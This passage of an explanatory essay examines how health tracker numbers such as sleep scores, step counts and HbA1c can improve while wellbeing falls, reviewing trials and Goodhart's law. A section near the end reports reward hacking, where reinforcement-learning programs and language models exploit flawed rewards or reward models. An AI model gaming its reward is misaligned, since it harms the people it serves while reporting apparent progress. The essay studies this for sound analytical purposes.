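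| Average change over the study | True count | 40% too low | 40% too high | True count plus lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that own activity is adequate (1–7) | +0.29 | −0.16 | +0.14 | +0.61 |
| Mental health (1–5) | +0.15 | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Self-esteem (1–5) | +0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Resting heart rate (beats per minute) | +0.8 | +3.9 | +3.6 | +0.9 |
| Average blood pressure (mmHg) | −2.4 | +1.7 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
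| Steps per day | +211 | 0 | −275 | +166 |

People who saw a falsely low step count did worse on mental health and self-esteem than those who saw their true count. They also reported eating more fatty food and less fruit and vegetables, and there was weaker evidence that they were in a bad mood more often. They didn't walk more, so the low count seems to have made them feel worse without motivating them.

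The effects were small. The difference in mental health was 0.20 on a five-point scale, and most of it came from the true-count group improving, while the low-count group declined little. So people shown the low count mainly missed a benefit they might have had.

The physical results are less convincing than they look. Zahrt and colleagues report that the low count raised heart rate and blood pressure, but heart rate rose almost as much in people whose count was too high, and it is hard to see how feeling inadequate could explain that. Blood pressure rose slightly in three of the four groups, including the one that saw true counts and took the lesson. It fell in the group that saw true counts without the lesson. Because this was the comparison group, the fall made the low count's effect on blood pressure look larger.

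Zahrt and colleagues call their study exploratory and didn't correct for the number of outcomes they tested. The low-count and true-count groups differed significantly on 6 of 17 outcomes, when chance alone would produce about one, so I take the overall pattern more seriously than any single result. Another weakness is that the analysis leaves out 45 people who started the study, 11 of them because they strongly suspected the researchers were manipulating the count.

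The participants averaged about 7,000 steps a day, so the false counts were around 4,200 and 9,800. Zahrt and colleagues suggest that the low count mattered more than the high one because 4,200 looks inactive, while 7,000 and 9,800 may have felt much alike, since both are respectable but short of the familiar goal of 10,000. If so, people respond to which side of a threshold they are on, and a company that sets the threshold partly determines how its users feel.

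This also means that a true count could have the same effect as the false low one. Zahrt and colleagues cite an average of about 4,800 steps a day for Americans. An accurate watch would show the average American a number not much higher than the one that upset people in this experiment. The benefits in the true-count group may not apply to people who walk that little, and those benefits are uncertain anyway because they come from comparing people before and after, with no group that went without a count throughout.

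People who took the lesson felt better about their activity than those who saw only a true count, and reported being more able to manage everyday tasks. They were also in a bad mood less often, though that difference could be due to chance. Both groups' watches showed equally accurate step counts, so the explanation that comes with a number can matter as well as the number.

### More steps, less enjoyment

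*The hidden cost of personal quantification* (Etkin, 2016) reports six experiments on whether measuring an activity makes it less enjoyable, even when the measurement is accurate and the person isn't ill. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes the experiments.

In one study, 95 students spent a day recording their thoughts while walking. One group was offered a pedometer to wear and check regularly, and all but four people accepted. The other group wore a pedometer with its display taped shut, supposedly to test how comfortable it was. The people who could see their steps walked farther but enjoyed walking less.

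Telling people to check a pedometer could itself make a walk feel like a chore. So in another experiment, with 100 people, some of those who could see their step count were told to look only if they wanted to, and 71% of them later said they had checked regularly. As before, people who could see their steps walked farther and enjoyed it less. They also said walking felt more like work, and they were less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

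This is probably the most direct evidence of divergence among these experiments, though on a small scale. People who could see their step count, the proxy, took more steps but felt worse than people who couldn't see it. But the experiment covers a single day, and the extra exercise may be worth a slightly less pleasant walk.

In reading experiments, people who could see how many pages they had read enjoyed reading less, unless the researchers had introduced reading as useful and educational. A count seems to make a pleasure feel like work, so it does less damage to something that already feels like work. In another experiment, 236 people read for eight minutes, some with a page count, and then all read for two more minutes without one. Those who had seen the count read less in the last two minutes, so a company that measured only the first eight would have concluded that counting was a success.

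The experiments don't quite support what Etkin told Duke, that people who choose to measure themselves are "the ones who are hurt by it". When nearly everyone accepts a free pedometer for a day, those who accept are just people in general, who may differ a lot from someone who spends several hundred dollars on a watch.

### A calorie app that did no measurable harm

Research on calorie apps shows how misleading a survey can be. In *Introducing Dietary Self-Monitoring to Undergraduate Women via a Calorie Counting App*, Hahn and colleagues (2021) note that observational studies find a strong link between recording food and the risk of an eating disorder. But in their randomised trial of college women, they found that introducing a calorie-counting app had no effect on mental health or health behaviours. This null result is more persuasive because the researchers had expected the app to increase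 the risk of eating disorders, according to the trial's registration, copied on trials.co.

The simplest explanation for the contrast is that women already at risk are more likely to count calories. But the trial left out the women for whom the app would be most dangerous. *Social media use and weight bias internalization*, which used data from the same 200 participants, reports that the trial excluded anyone who had ever been diagnosed with an eating disorder, scored as high risk on a questionnaire, or had tracked their food in the past year. These exclusions were ethically sensible, but they mean the trial isn't evidence against the reports of patients who said an app had made their illness worse.

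The trial also couldn't have detected rare harm. If about 100 women used the app and it seriously harms one woman in a hundred, there is a 37% chance that nobody in the trial would have been affected. The trial does show that calorie counting isn't generally harmful to young women at low risk, at least over the length of the study, which is evidence against treating every food log as a danger.

### When sleep feedback helps

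The most important result in favour of trackers comes from people with insomnia. *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables improve insomnia?* (Spina, Andrillon and colleagues, 2023) reports the Novel Insomnia Treatment Experiment, an Australian trial with 113 participants. Everyone received a Fitbit and a headband that records brain activity. Half could see their Fitbit data, got weekly reports comparing data from their devices with their sleep diary, and had a session on interpreting the differences. The other half could not see their data and had a session of sleep education instead.

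After five weeks, the group with feedback averaged 11.2 on the Insomnia Severity Index (ISI), a questionnaire scored from 0 to 28, and the education group averaged 13.3. Both had started at about 17. The difference of 2.0 points is modest, and Spina and colleagues note that it is smaller than the usual effect of CBT-I. But someone who had read only the case reports on orthosomnia would expect the feedback group to do worse than the education group.

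The content of the feedback probably explains much of this. At the start, participants thought they slept about 39 minutes less than their Fitbit recorded, so the feedback was usually good news. Some of it may have been false, because Fitbits tend to record lying awake as sleep. That error could hide a real sleep problem, but it may also have comforted people who underestimated their sleep.

Spina and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment by Tang and Harvey in which people with insomnia worked out the gap between how long they thought they had slept and what a motion sensor recorded. These participants improved more than those who were only told that such gaps exist, which suggests that seeing one's own number can help more than the explanation alone.

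The Australian trial can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the guidance, though. The feedback group's session lasted about an hour, twice as long as the education group's, and a trainee psychologist ran both. Participants also knew which programme they were in. The benefit was narrow, since the two groups didn't differ meaningfully in anxiety, depression, fatigue or how much poor sleep interfered with their days. Because the trial excluded anyone who had used a Fitbit in the previous month, it would have missed many people who were already preoccupied with their data.

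There is less evidence for feedback given without a psychologist. In *The Effects of Objective Push-Type Sleep Feedback on Habitual Sleep Behavior*, Takeuchi, Suwa and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 31 Japanese office workers to receive either daily messages about their "sleep debt" or no messages for almost three weeks. The messages warned that sleep debt harms physical and mental health, and ended, "Adjust your daytime behavior to cancel your debt." The group that received them had steadier bedtimes and reported less sleepiness and fatigue on waking. Their mood was no worse, though the warnings might have been expected to worry them. They didn't sleep longer or rate their work better.

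These workers mostly received good news too. The app calculated sleep debt from how long people said they usually slept, about six and a half hours, but their wristbands recorded about seven and a half, so the typical worker would have had a surplus. The sample was also tiny, and the researchers dropped four people for answering too few questions, all from the group without messages.

Kelly Baron, who led the original report on orthosomnia, now uses trackers in treatment. *Using consumer sleep trackers for sleep extension interventions* (Taylor, Takgbajouah and colleagues, 2026), on which she is the senior researcher, describes two trials that combined a Fitbit with short weekly coaching calls for people who slept too little or at irregular times. Most comments from participants were positive, and one participant became "less pessimistic about my sleep". Others felt discouraged when they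 looked at their data on their own and saw that they had missed a goal. Both trials excluded people with significant insomnia, and the comments had no comparison group, so they show that many people accept coached tracking but not that it is safe for those most likely to worry.

### Small gains without less insomnia

*Effectiveness of Wearable Digital Therapeutics in Improving Sleep Outcomes* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined 16 randomised trials published up to May 2026, with 910 participants. People with wearable devices fell asleep 4.5 minutes faster by objective measures. By their own reports, they slept 19 minutes longer and their sleep efficiency was 2 percentage points higher. Their Insomnia Severity Index scores were 1.8 points lower on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 4.3 points lower to 0.7 points higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

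People with insomnia want to stop suffering from bad nights, and falling asleep a few minutes sooner is a proxy for that. The ISI is a closer measure because it covers distress and daytime problems as well as sleep. People fell asleep sooner without a clear benefit on the ISI, which is a reason not to advertise falling asleep faster as a cure for insomnia.

The best estimate is that scores on the Insomnia Severity Index (ISI) improved slightly. Divergence would require them to get worse, so this isn't evidence of harm. The interval includes a worthwhile average improvement but only a very small average worsening. The two results also come from different sets of trials. Five measured the time to fall asleep objectively and ten measured the ISI, so the results don't show that the same people fell asleep faster and felt no better.

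Zhu and colleagues' estimate of the improvement in self-reported sleep efficiency looks too precise to trust. They put it between 1.90 and 2.11 percentage points, based on four trials with 220 people. Sleep efficiency typically varies between people by around ten points, as it did in the experiment by Robson and colleagues, so a sample of 220 could estimate the difference only to within about three points either way.

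The meta-analysis contains very little evidence about tracker scores. Most of the devices were treatments, such as headsets that stimulate the brain and glasses that block blue light. Only two trials tested Fitbits, and in both the comparison group had an insomnia programme without the tracker. One had 19 participants, and 44% of people dropped out of the other. The paper therefore doesn't prove that sleep scores are harmless or that they are useless.

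### Who is affected, by what feedback, and for how long

The clearest experimental evidence that a bad sleep score can make the day feel worse comes from people with insomnia. These experiments don't show whether they are more sensitive than everyone else, because none gave the same false score to people with and without insomnia. Low step counts affected ordinary adults, and seeing a step count made walking less enjoyable for people with no particular problem.

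The experiments mostly left out people like those in the case reports. The calorie trial excluded women at risk of eating disorders, the Australian trial excluded recent Fitbit users, and Semler and Harvey had to exclude anyone with current depression. These exclusions were defensible, but they mean the average effects probably understate how much a number can harm the most susceptible users.

The effect of feedback seems to depend on whether the number is better or worse than the person would otherwise have believed. In the sham experiments, people felt worse after bad feedback than after good feedback. In the Australian trial, the device usually reported more sleep than people thought they were getting, and their insomnia improved. This would explain most of the apparent conflict between the studies, although nobody designed them to test it. It would also mean that the same score of 70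 could reassure one user and upset another, so showing a score may have an average effect close to zero while still helping or harming individual users. Etkin's results are a partial exception, since merely seeing an accurate count reduced people's enjoyment.

The effects of false sleep scores have been measured over hours or days, and those of false step counts over four weeks.

Orthosomnia and compulsive tracking presumably take months to develop, and no experiment here gave people bad scores for that long. People might get used to the scores, or the worry might build up. Semler and Harvey saw no clear change in either direction over three days, but that is far too short to tell.

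The experiments therefore support the claim that a number can make someone feel worse even when nothing is wrong with their body, which is narrower than the causal claim in many articles about orthosomnia. Whether a number can give a good sleeper insomnia or a healthy person an eating disorder remains untested. For heart and glucose readings, even the narrower claim depends on case reports, comparisons between people who chose to use a device and people who didn't, and reasoning from the sleep and activity experiments.

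## Working out how a target can be met while wellbeing falls

The sham experiments found that a bad number can make people feel worse. Divergence is harder to explain, because the number improves while the person gets worse. Economists and AI researchers study this problem under the name Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The British economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. For instance, a sleep score might be a fairly good match for how rested people feel until they start trying to raise it.

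The regularity can collapse for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. For health targets, a slightly different list of four routes to divergence is more useful:

- The proxy contains error, and choosing whatever gives the best number favours the error (regressional).
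- The proxy tracks wellbeing only within a normal range, and the person leaves that range (extremal).
- An action moves the proxy without moving what the proxy stands for (causal).
- Measuring or pursuing the proxy is itself harmful.

This list leaves out the adversarial mechanism, which involves someone with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant explain that such people work through the other mechanisms, so a separate entry would add little here. The usual adversarial example, possibly a legend, is people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A company that profits from rising scores could be in a similar position.

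Manheim and Garrabrant's paper has no separate category for harm caused by the pursuit itself. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal, but a person can harm themselves by chasing sleep even if sleep remains good for them. This harm could be called a causal effect, since the pursuit is an action with consequences. In their model, though, simply manipulating the metric leaves the goal unchanged, whereas here wellbeing falls.

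### Choosing the error along with the improvement

Suppose someone tries several bedtime routines for a week each and keeps the one with the best score. That routine is probably decent, with a score also raised by lucky errors. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the proxy equals the goal plus random error. If the error varies as much as the real differences between routines, and both follow a bell curve, about half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. The person will gain less than they expected, but on average they will still do better than if they had picked a routine at random. Ordinary random error therefore makes a target less useful, but it doesn't cause wellbeing to fall as the score rises.

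In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large errors occur. If such errors are common enough, the highest scores can come mostly from error, and pursuing them can make things worse.

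Sleep trackers tend to count lying still as sleep, so a person can easily raise their recorded sleep by staying in bed longer. Suppose someone uses the device from the earlier example, which detects 95% of sleep and 50% of wakefulness. If they spend seven and a half hours in bed and sleep for 6 hours 54 minutes, it will record 6 hours 51 minutes of sleep. If they then spend nine and a half hours in bed and sleep for 6 hours 42 minutes, it will record 7 hours 46 minutes. Their recorded sleep rises by 55 minutes, although they slept 12 minutes less and lay awake for over two hours longer.

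A perfect sensor would prevent this mistake, but hours of sleep would still be an imperfect measure of being rested.

### Leaving the range where the number means something

Losing ten kilograms may help someone with obesity but could kill someone with anorexia. Under a weight-loss target with no lower limit, both losses count as progress.

Blood glucose may work in a similar way. *Association between haemoglobin A1c and all-cause and cause-specific mortality* followed middle-aged and older Koreans for about 16 years and found a U-shaped relationship between death and HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose. Compared with people at 5.5–5.9%, those at 6.0–6.4% had a 50% higher risk of death and those below 5.0% had a 74% higher risk. *J-curve relationship between long term glycemic control and mortality in diabetic patients* studied people with diabetes who had suffered a heart attack. Their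 risk of death was lowest at an HbA1c of 6.5–7.0% and about twice as high at lower levels.

These curves don't prove that lowering glucose is dangerous. Some illnesses lower HbA1c, so a low reading can be a sign of poor health instead of its cause. *HbA1c Measured in Stored Erythrocytes Is Positively Linearly Associated with Mortality* also found a straight line instead of a curve in 4,345 Europeans with diabetes, with the risk of death rising by 11% for each additional percentage point of HbA1c. Given this mixed evidence, a company can't reasonably assume that lower is always better, especially for customers whose glucose is already normal.

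*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, warns that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate than ordinary error because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range. Data from typical users may show no sign of trouble, since few of them have gone far enough outside that range to encounter it.

### Moving only the number

Someone who swings their arm while watching television can raise their step count without becoming fitter. Manheim and Garrabrant give the equivalent example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't help them learn.

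Someone can raise their score without benefiting even when they aren't trying to game it. Apple's sleep score rewards a regular bedtime, and people with regular bedtimes may well sleep better, but this could be partly because people with settled, less stressful lives tend to have both. To the extent that this is true, a worried parent who forces themselves into bed at eleven every night will earn the points without sleeping better.

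Changing only the number leaves wellbeing where it was, so wellbeing falls only if pursuing the target also does some harm. The person who swings their arms to add steps might skip an evening walk because the count has already reached 10,000. The woman in the earlier example who replaced porridge with bacon flattened her glucose curve, but her diet got worse in ways the sensor couldn't detect.

### Harm from the pursuit itself

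Mr. R, the patient who pressured himself every night to reach eight hours of sleep, would have had the same problem with a perfect tracker. An accurate sensor can't stop people from checking their numbers, trying harder to fall asleep, giving up their evenings or judging the day by the result. If these behaviors cause the harm, even perfect accuracy won't remove it.

A more accurate tracker could make things worse for some people. A perfect tracker would have taken away any false comfort the Australians with insomnia got from their Fitbits. Its readings would also be harder to dismiss after a bad night.

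Seeing a number and pursuing it can each do harm. In Etkin's experiments, seeing an accurate step count made walking less enjoyable. A person who goes to bed at half past nine to raise their sleep score is harmed mostly by the early bedtime, and may keep to it after the app hides the score. Hiding a number is therefore only a partial remedy once a habit has formed.

The proxy and wellbeing diverge only if pursuing the target does more harm than the improvement in the proxy does good.

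### A toy model of time in bed

A small model with invented numbers shows how this can happen when the sensor makes no errors at all. Let T be the hours a person spends in bed, which must be at least 7, and S the hours they sleep:

S = 6.5 + 0.2(T − 7)

Each extra hour in bed brings 0.2 hours of sleep (12 minutes) and 48 minutes of lying awake. Wellbeing, W, rises by one point for each hour asleep and falls by half a point for each hour awake in bed:

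W = S − 0.5(T − S)

| Hours in bed (T) | Hours asleep (S) | Hours awake in bed | Share of time in bed asleep | Wellbeing (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 93% | 6.25 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 84% | 6.05 |
| 9 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 77% | 5.85 |

Someone who goes from seven hours in bed to nine sleeps 24 minutes more, and a perfect tracker would report this gain. Their wellbeing still falls from 6.25 to 5.85, because the extra sleep adds 0.4 points and the extra 1.6 hours awake in bed take away 0.8. An app whose goal was hours of sleep would record steady progress.

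The result depends on how much sleep an extra hour in bed brings. Under this formula, 20 minutes of extra sleep leaves wellbeing unchanged, because the other 40 minutes awake lower it as much as the sleep raises it. Many people would gain more sleep than that. In *Limited Benefit of Sleep Extension on Cognitive Deficits During Total Sleep Deprivation*, healthy adults increased their time in bed from 8.2 to 9.8 hours and their sleep from 7.0 to 8.2 hours. That is 45 minutes of sleep for each extra hour in bed, which would raise wellbeing from 6.4 to 7.4 under the same formula. The experiment lasted only six nights, and the gain might shrink as people catch up on sleep. Still, the same advice to go to bed earlier can help someone who is short of sleep and hurt someone who already sleeps as much as they can.

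The model is much too simple to predict anyone's sleep. It uses straight lines and breaks down below seven hours in bed, where it gives impossible results such as 6.3 hours of sleep from six hours in bed. It also leaves out worry, daytime tiredness and the learned association between the bed and being awake. Nobody has measured the half-point penalty for an hour awake, which will vary between a person who listens happily to the radio and one who watches the clock.

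It is also unclear how many people with insomnia behave this way. The guideline *Management of adult insomnia in Australia* states that they often spend longer in bed to get as much sleep as possible, and that this can keep insomnia going. But *Is insomnia disorder associated with time in bed extension?* found no clear evidence that people with insomnia spent longer in bed than good sleepers, or than they had before their insomnia began, although they did spend more of that time awake. The model therefore fits insomnia in general less well than it fits a tracker user who has started going to bed early to raise a score.

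### Cutting time in bed to treat insomnia

Sleep restriction therapy, which Spielman and colleagues introduced in 1987, reverses the change in the model by shortening time in bed. When a person in the model cuts their time in bed from nine hours to seven, they sleep 24 minutes less and lie awake 96 minutes less, and their wellbeing rises from 5.85 to 6.25.

A therapist first sets the time in bed to roughly match how long the patient reports sleeping. Someone who sleeps for five of their eight hours in bed would start with five. *Diagnosis and treatment of chronic insomnia* describes a version in which the therapist then checks the patient's sleep efficiency each week, adding 15 to 20 minutes in bed if it exceeds 90% and removing the same amount if it is below 80%, but never reducing the total below five hours.

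This treatment also uses a numerical target, so such targets aren't harmful in themselves. Its rule has protections that a typical sleep goal lacks. The five-hour minimum stops patients from pushing their sleep efficiency close to 100% by spending very little time in bed, and patients whose efficiency is high are allowed more time in bed. A therapist also sees how the patient is coping.

Shorter nights probably help by building up a stronger need for sleep, so the patient falls asleep faster and wakes less. *The Adherence Conundrum of Sleep Restriction Therapy for Insomnia* adds that the treatment may challenge beliefs such as needing at least eight hours, and that it stops people from lying in to make up for a bad night. The paper also cites good evidence that the restriction matters, from a trial in which restricting time in bed as well as keeping it regular reduced insomnia more than regularity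 alone.

*Clinical and cost-effectiveness of nurse-delivered sleep restriction therapy for insomnia* (Kyle, Siriwardena and colleagues, 2023) reports the HABIT trial, the largest test described here, which ran in 35 general practices in England. The researchers randomly assigned 642 adults with insomnia to either four sessions of sleep restriction with a nurse plus a booklet of sleep advice, or the booklet alone. Both groups began at about 17.5 on the Insomnia Severity Index. After six months, the sleep restriction group averaged 10.9 and the booklet group 13.9. The adjusted difference was 3.05 points (95% confidence interval 2.28 to 3.83), and it was almost as large after a year.

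*Nurse-delivered sleep restriction therapy to improve insomnia disorder in primary care* (Kyle, Bower and Yu, 2024), the trial's full report, gives other measures of wellbeing. People in the sleep restriction group were less depressed, and poor sleep interfered less with their activities. At six months, 42% of them had improved by at least eight points on the insomnia index, compared with 17% of the booklet group.

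Their sleep duration tells a more complicated story, because the two ways of measuring it disagreed:

| Average sleep per night after six months | Sleep restriction | Booklet only | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep diary | 392 minutes | 374 minutes | 17.5 minutes more |
| Wrist motion sensor | 422 minutes | 443 minutes | 15 minutes less |

An app that used the wrist sensor's figure as its target would have recorded the treatment as a failure while the patients were getting better. This is the reverse of a target being met while wellbeing falls, and it is the trial's most useful result for anyone choosing a target for a sleep coach. An app that used the sensor's sleep efficiency instead would have recorded a small improvement of 1.6 percentage points at six months, though the difference was no longer clear after a year.

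The toy model assumes that the patients really slept less, but this is less certain. The wrist sensor recorded 69 minutes more sleep than the diaries in the booklet group, but only 30 minutes more in the sleep restriction group. If the sensor mistook quiet wakefulness for sleep, people who spent less time lying awake would appear to have lost sleep. The sensor and diary averages also come from partly different people. At six months, only 34% of participants provided sensor data on sleep duration and 41% provided diaries. Kyle and colleagues explain that this was mainly because the pandemic stopped them from sending out the equipment.

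The insomnia result is much more secure, since 85% of participants completed that questionnaire at six months. But part of the three-point difference may have arisen because participants knew which treatment they were getting and only one group got a nurse's attention. More people in the sleep restriction group also did not return the questionnaire (20%, against 9%), although the result barely changed when the researchers allowed for missing answers.

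HABIT also provides some evidence about effort, which keeps people awake according to Espie's theory. After three months, people in the sleep restriction group were trying less hard to sleep and were calmer at bedtime. The researchers estimated that sleep effort and two kinds of bedtime arousal each accounted for 15% to 36% of the later improvement in insomnia. These percentages overlap, so they can't be added. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because insomnia had already improved by three months and people who sleep better have less reason to try.

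Sleep restriction has side effects. An earlier study led by Simon Kyle, listed by CaHRU's *Objective Impact on Sleep and Daytime Functioning of Sleep Restriction Therapy*, linked the treatment to shorter measured sleep, more daytime sleepiness and worse vigilance. HABIT found no difference between the groups in falls, accidents or falling asleep at the wheel, but several of these events were too rare for the trial to rule out a small increase. A 2026 conference abstract by Zhang and Khatami, *Heterogeneous daily vigilance responses during supervised in-lab CBT-I in insomnia*, is somewhat reassuring. Among 56 patients who spent two weeks in a Swiss clinic sleeping five to six hours a night, sleep quality improved and vigilance did not systematically change. The study had no comparison group, and patients under constant supervision are safer than someone following an app at home.

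HABIT shows that cutting time in bed can relieve insomnia, but it doesn't prove that spending longer in bed causes insomnia, so it is incomplete evidence about orthosomnia. The trial didn't select people for chasing a tracker score, and their insomnia had typically lasted ten years. A trial that asked good sleepers to spend longer in bed for months to raise a score would test the cause directly.

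### Lower glucose and more deaths

Medicine has a more serious example. People with type 2 diabetes who have higher HbA1c also have more heart attacks and strokes, so doctors had good reason to think that lowering it would protect them. *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports the ACCORD trial, which tested this in 10,251 patients who had cardiovascular disease or a raised risk of it. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0% in one group and between 7.0% and 7.9% in the other.

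*Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* reports that the proxy improved as planned, falling from 8.1% to 6.4% with intensive treatment and to 7.5% with standard treatment. But 257 people (about 5%) died in the intensive group, compared with 203 (about 4%) in the standard group. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment early, after about three and a half years. According to a summary by the Saudi medicines regulator, SFDA (2008), the risk of death was 22% higher with intensive treatment, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 46%. The lower end of that range is close to no effect, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

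The trial's main outcome combined heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease. These events were slightly less common in the intensive group, with 352 cases against 371 in the standard group, though the difference could be due to chance. Counting only these events, or measuring only HbA1c, would not have revealed the excess deaths.

The increase in deaths in ACCORD is unlikely to have happened only because 6.4% was too low for its patients. ADVANCE, a trial of 11,140 patients, also brought HbA1c down to 6.4% and found no increase in deaths. Its patients had started at 7.2%, so their levels had less far to fall. Only 2.7% of its intensive group had severe hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood glucose, compared with 16.2% in ACCORD. The two trials reached the same HbA1c with quite different results, which suggests that the way doctors lowered it, or the kind of patient they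 treated, made the difference.

Hypoglycaemia, an obvious possible cause, doesn't fully account for the deaths. *Different levels of hypoglycemia in patients with type 2 diabetes* reports that among ACCORD patients who had severe episodes, the yearly death rate was higher with standard treatment than with intensive treatment. The intensive group also took more drugs, and more of them gained over 10 kg. The harm most likely came from pursuing the target, though nobody has established which part of the treatment was responsible.

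ACCORD shows that a proxy can improve while more people die, even when it is strongly linked to disease and doctors have good reasons to trust it. The trial isn't evidence that a glucose app endangers healthy customers, because its patients were sick and took powerful drugs under medical supervision. Someone who takes no glucose-lowering drugs is very unlikely to lower their glucose to a dangerous level by skipping porridge. The patients also died of physical causes, whereas orthosomnia works through attention and worry. Lower glucose isn't generally bad for people with diabetes. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* describes an earlier trial in newly diagnosed patients, in which strict glucose control reduced damage to small blood vessels.

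### Software that pursues a target

AI researchers can study the problem more freely because they can push a target as far as they like without hurting anyone. Many AI systems use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and repeats those that earn a numerical reward. If the reward is a flawed proxy, the software may learn to exploit the flaw. Researchers call this exploitation reward hacking.

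In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed rewards in simulations, including one involving glucose. Every five minutes, a program used the past four hours of a simulated patient's glucose and insulin data to set the insulin dose. It learned to reduce a medical measure of the risk of dangerously low glucose. Larger programs reduced this risk more than smaller ones, but used more insulin to do it.

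The true goal in the simulation was to minimize the expected cost of treatment for a patient with little money. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit was worth about 4,200 units of insulin. The larger programs' treatment cost more overall, but the patient was at lower risk. The simulation is therefore a fair example of a target that omits something the patient cares about, but not of glucose readings improving while health worsens, which limits its use as a parallel to a health assistant.

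Their traffic simulation is a closer match. The true goal was to shorten the average commute, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller programs merged a car onto the highway normally, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road so that the more numerous cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. The average speed rose, but the people in the stopped car made no progress. An assistant could similarly raise its users' average score while making a few of them worse off.

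Pan and colleagues found that the true goal suffered with five of the nine flawed rewards, so optimising a flawed proxy doesn't always harm the true goal. The two were usually positively correlated, even when the software was exploiting the difference between them. A sleep score that correlates well with how rested people feel could therefore still be a bad target, so a trial needs a stricter test of a proxy than correlation. In four cases the software's behaviour changed suddenly as the programs got larger. The glucose controller wasn't one of these, and its costs rose without a sudden jump.

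More recent research concerns language models, which developers often train with a reward model, a second AI system that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that as a language model optimises harder for the predicted preference, the true quality of its answers first rises, then stalls or falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows this down, but each round helps less.

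Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how far a system can optimize against a reward model before its answers stop improving. They treated a large model's judgments as correct and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons between answers. For each question, they picked the answer that the smaller model scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates. The best achievable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that improvement by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that choosing from ten times as many candidates requires roughly ten times as many comparisons.

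The exact formula is uncertain, since a plain logarithm fitted some of the results equally well, but the returns to extra data clearly diminish. For a health assistant, the equivalent would be searching thousands of plans for the one with the highest predicted sleep score. The more plans it searches, the more information it needs about how people actually feel. Otherwise, it will increasingly choose plans that rate highly because of errors in the score.

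Better models don't reliably solve this. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, larger programs often exploited the reward more. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the opposite trend in much larger models, but even its best combination of model size and reward design left a hacking rate of 11.9%. It also found that average results could improve even when over a quarter of individual results got worse. These studies used very different systems and tasks, so they don't settle whether a more capable health assistant would be safer.

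The machine-learning results have two important gaps as evidence about health. Aouad and colleagues' true judge was itself an AI model, so even their best measure of quality only approximated what people want. None of these experiments included a person who could see the score and worry about it. They are good evidence that intensive search can exploit a proxy's errors and omissions, but they can't test the main harm in orthosomnia, which comes from how pursuing the number affects the person.

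## Judging how far the evidence carries over to AI coaches

The case for worrying about AI coaches, meaning health assistants that steer people toward a target, has three premises:

1. Health numbers harm some of the people who follow them.
2. An AI coach delivers such numbers and presses people to act on them.
3. Nothing in the way developers build or train the coach offsets the harm.

If all three hold, AI coaches will harm some users, and perhaps more than trackers do, since a tracker mostly shows people the number without pressing them to act on it. There is decent evidence that numbers harm some people. Coaches vary a lot in how hard they press people to act on the numbers, and hardly anyone has tested whether good coaching offsets the harm.

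### Who does the optimising

In the clinical cases, the device displayed a number and the person made nearly all the decisions. Mr. R set his own eight-hour sleep target, and the woman who took 916 ECGs decided when to take each one, although notifications prompted some of the checking. These cases are direct evidence of how people behave when they have a target, but only indirect evidence about software that pursues one, such as a program that chooses a user's bedtime to meet a sleep goal.

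The machine-learning experiments have the opposite gap, since they involved software pursuing a target but no person who could worry about it. An AI coach combines the two, and evidence about each alone doesn't show how they interact. A coach might take over the work of chasing the number, which could be a relief. It might also keep someone chasing a number that they would otherwise have forgotten within a few months.

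Evidence about physical harm carries over to AI coaches more safely than evidence about worry. A plan that is bad for the body does the same harm whether a person or software came up with it. Someone who can sleep only seven hours, for example, will lie awake if they spend nine and a half in bed. The same is true of plans that involve eating too little or running on a sprained ankle. Harm from worry is harder to predict, because it depends on how the coach presents the number and how the person takes it.

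The sham experiments offer limited evidence about AI coaches. A bad sleep score made people with insomnia feel worse that day, so a coach that passes on the same score risks the same effect. But nobody in those experiments talked the participants through the score. A coach's explanation could matter a good deal, as the short lesson did in the step-count experiment.

### How hard current coaches press

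Google replaced its Fitbit app with Google Health, which includes an AI Health Coach (Bhatia, 2026, *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love*). Blake (2026), in *'The coach suggested I ditch my dog'*, reported complaints about the coach's fitness advice, including one that it had suggested a user ditch their dog. TechRadar's *It 'inanely comments on things you've already done'* reported that many users wanted to hide the coach and that an update now let them. The coach is a paid feature that people can turn off (Persaud, 2026, *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?*).

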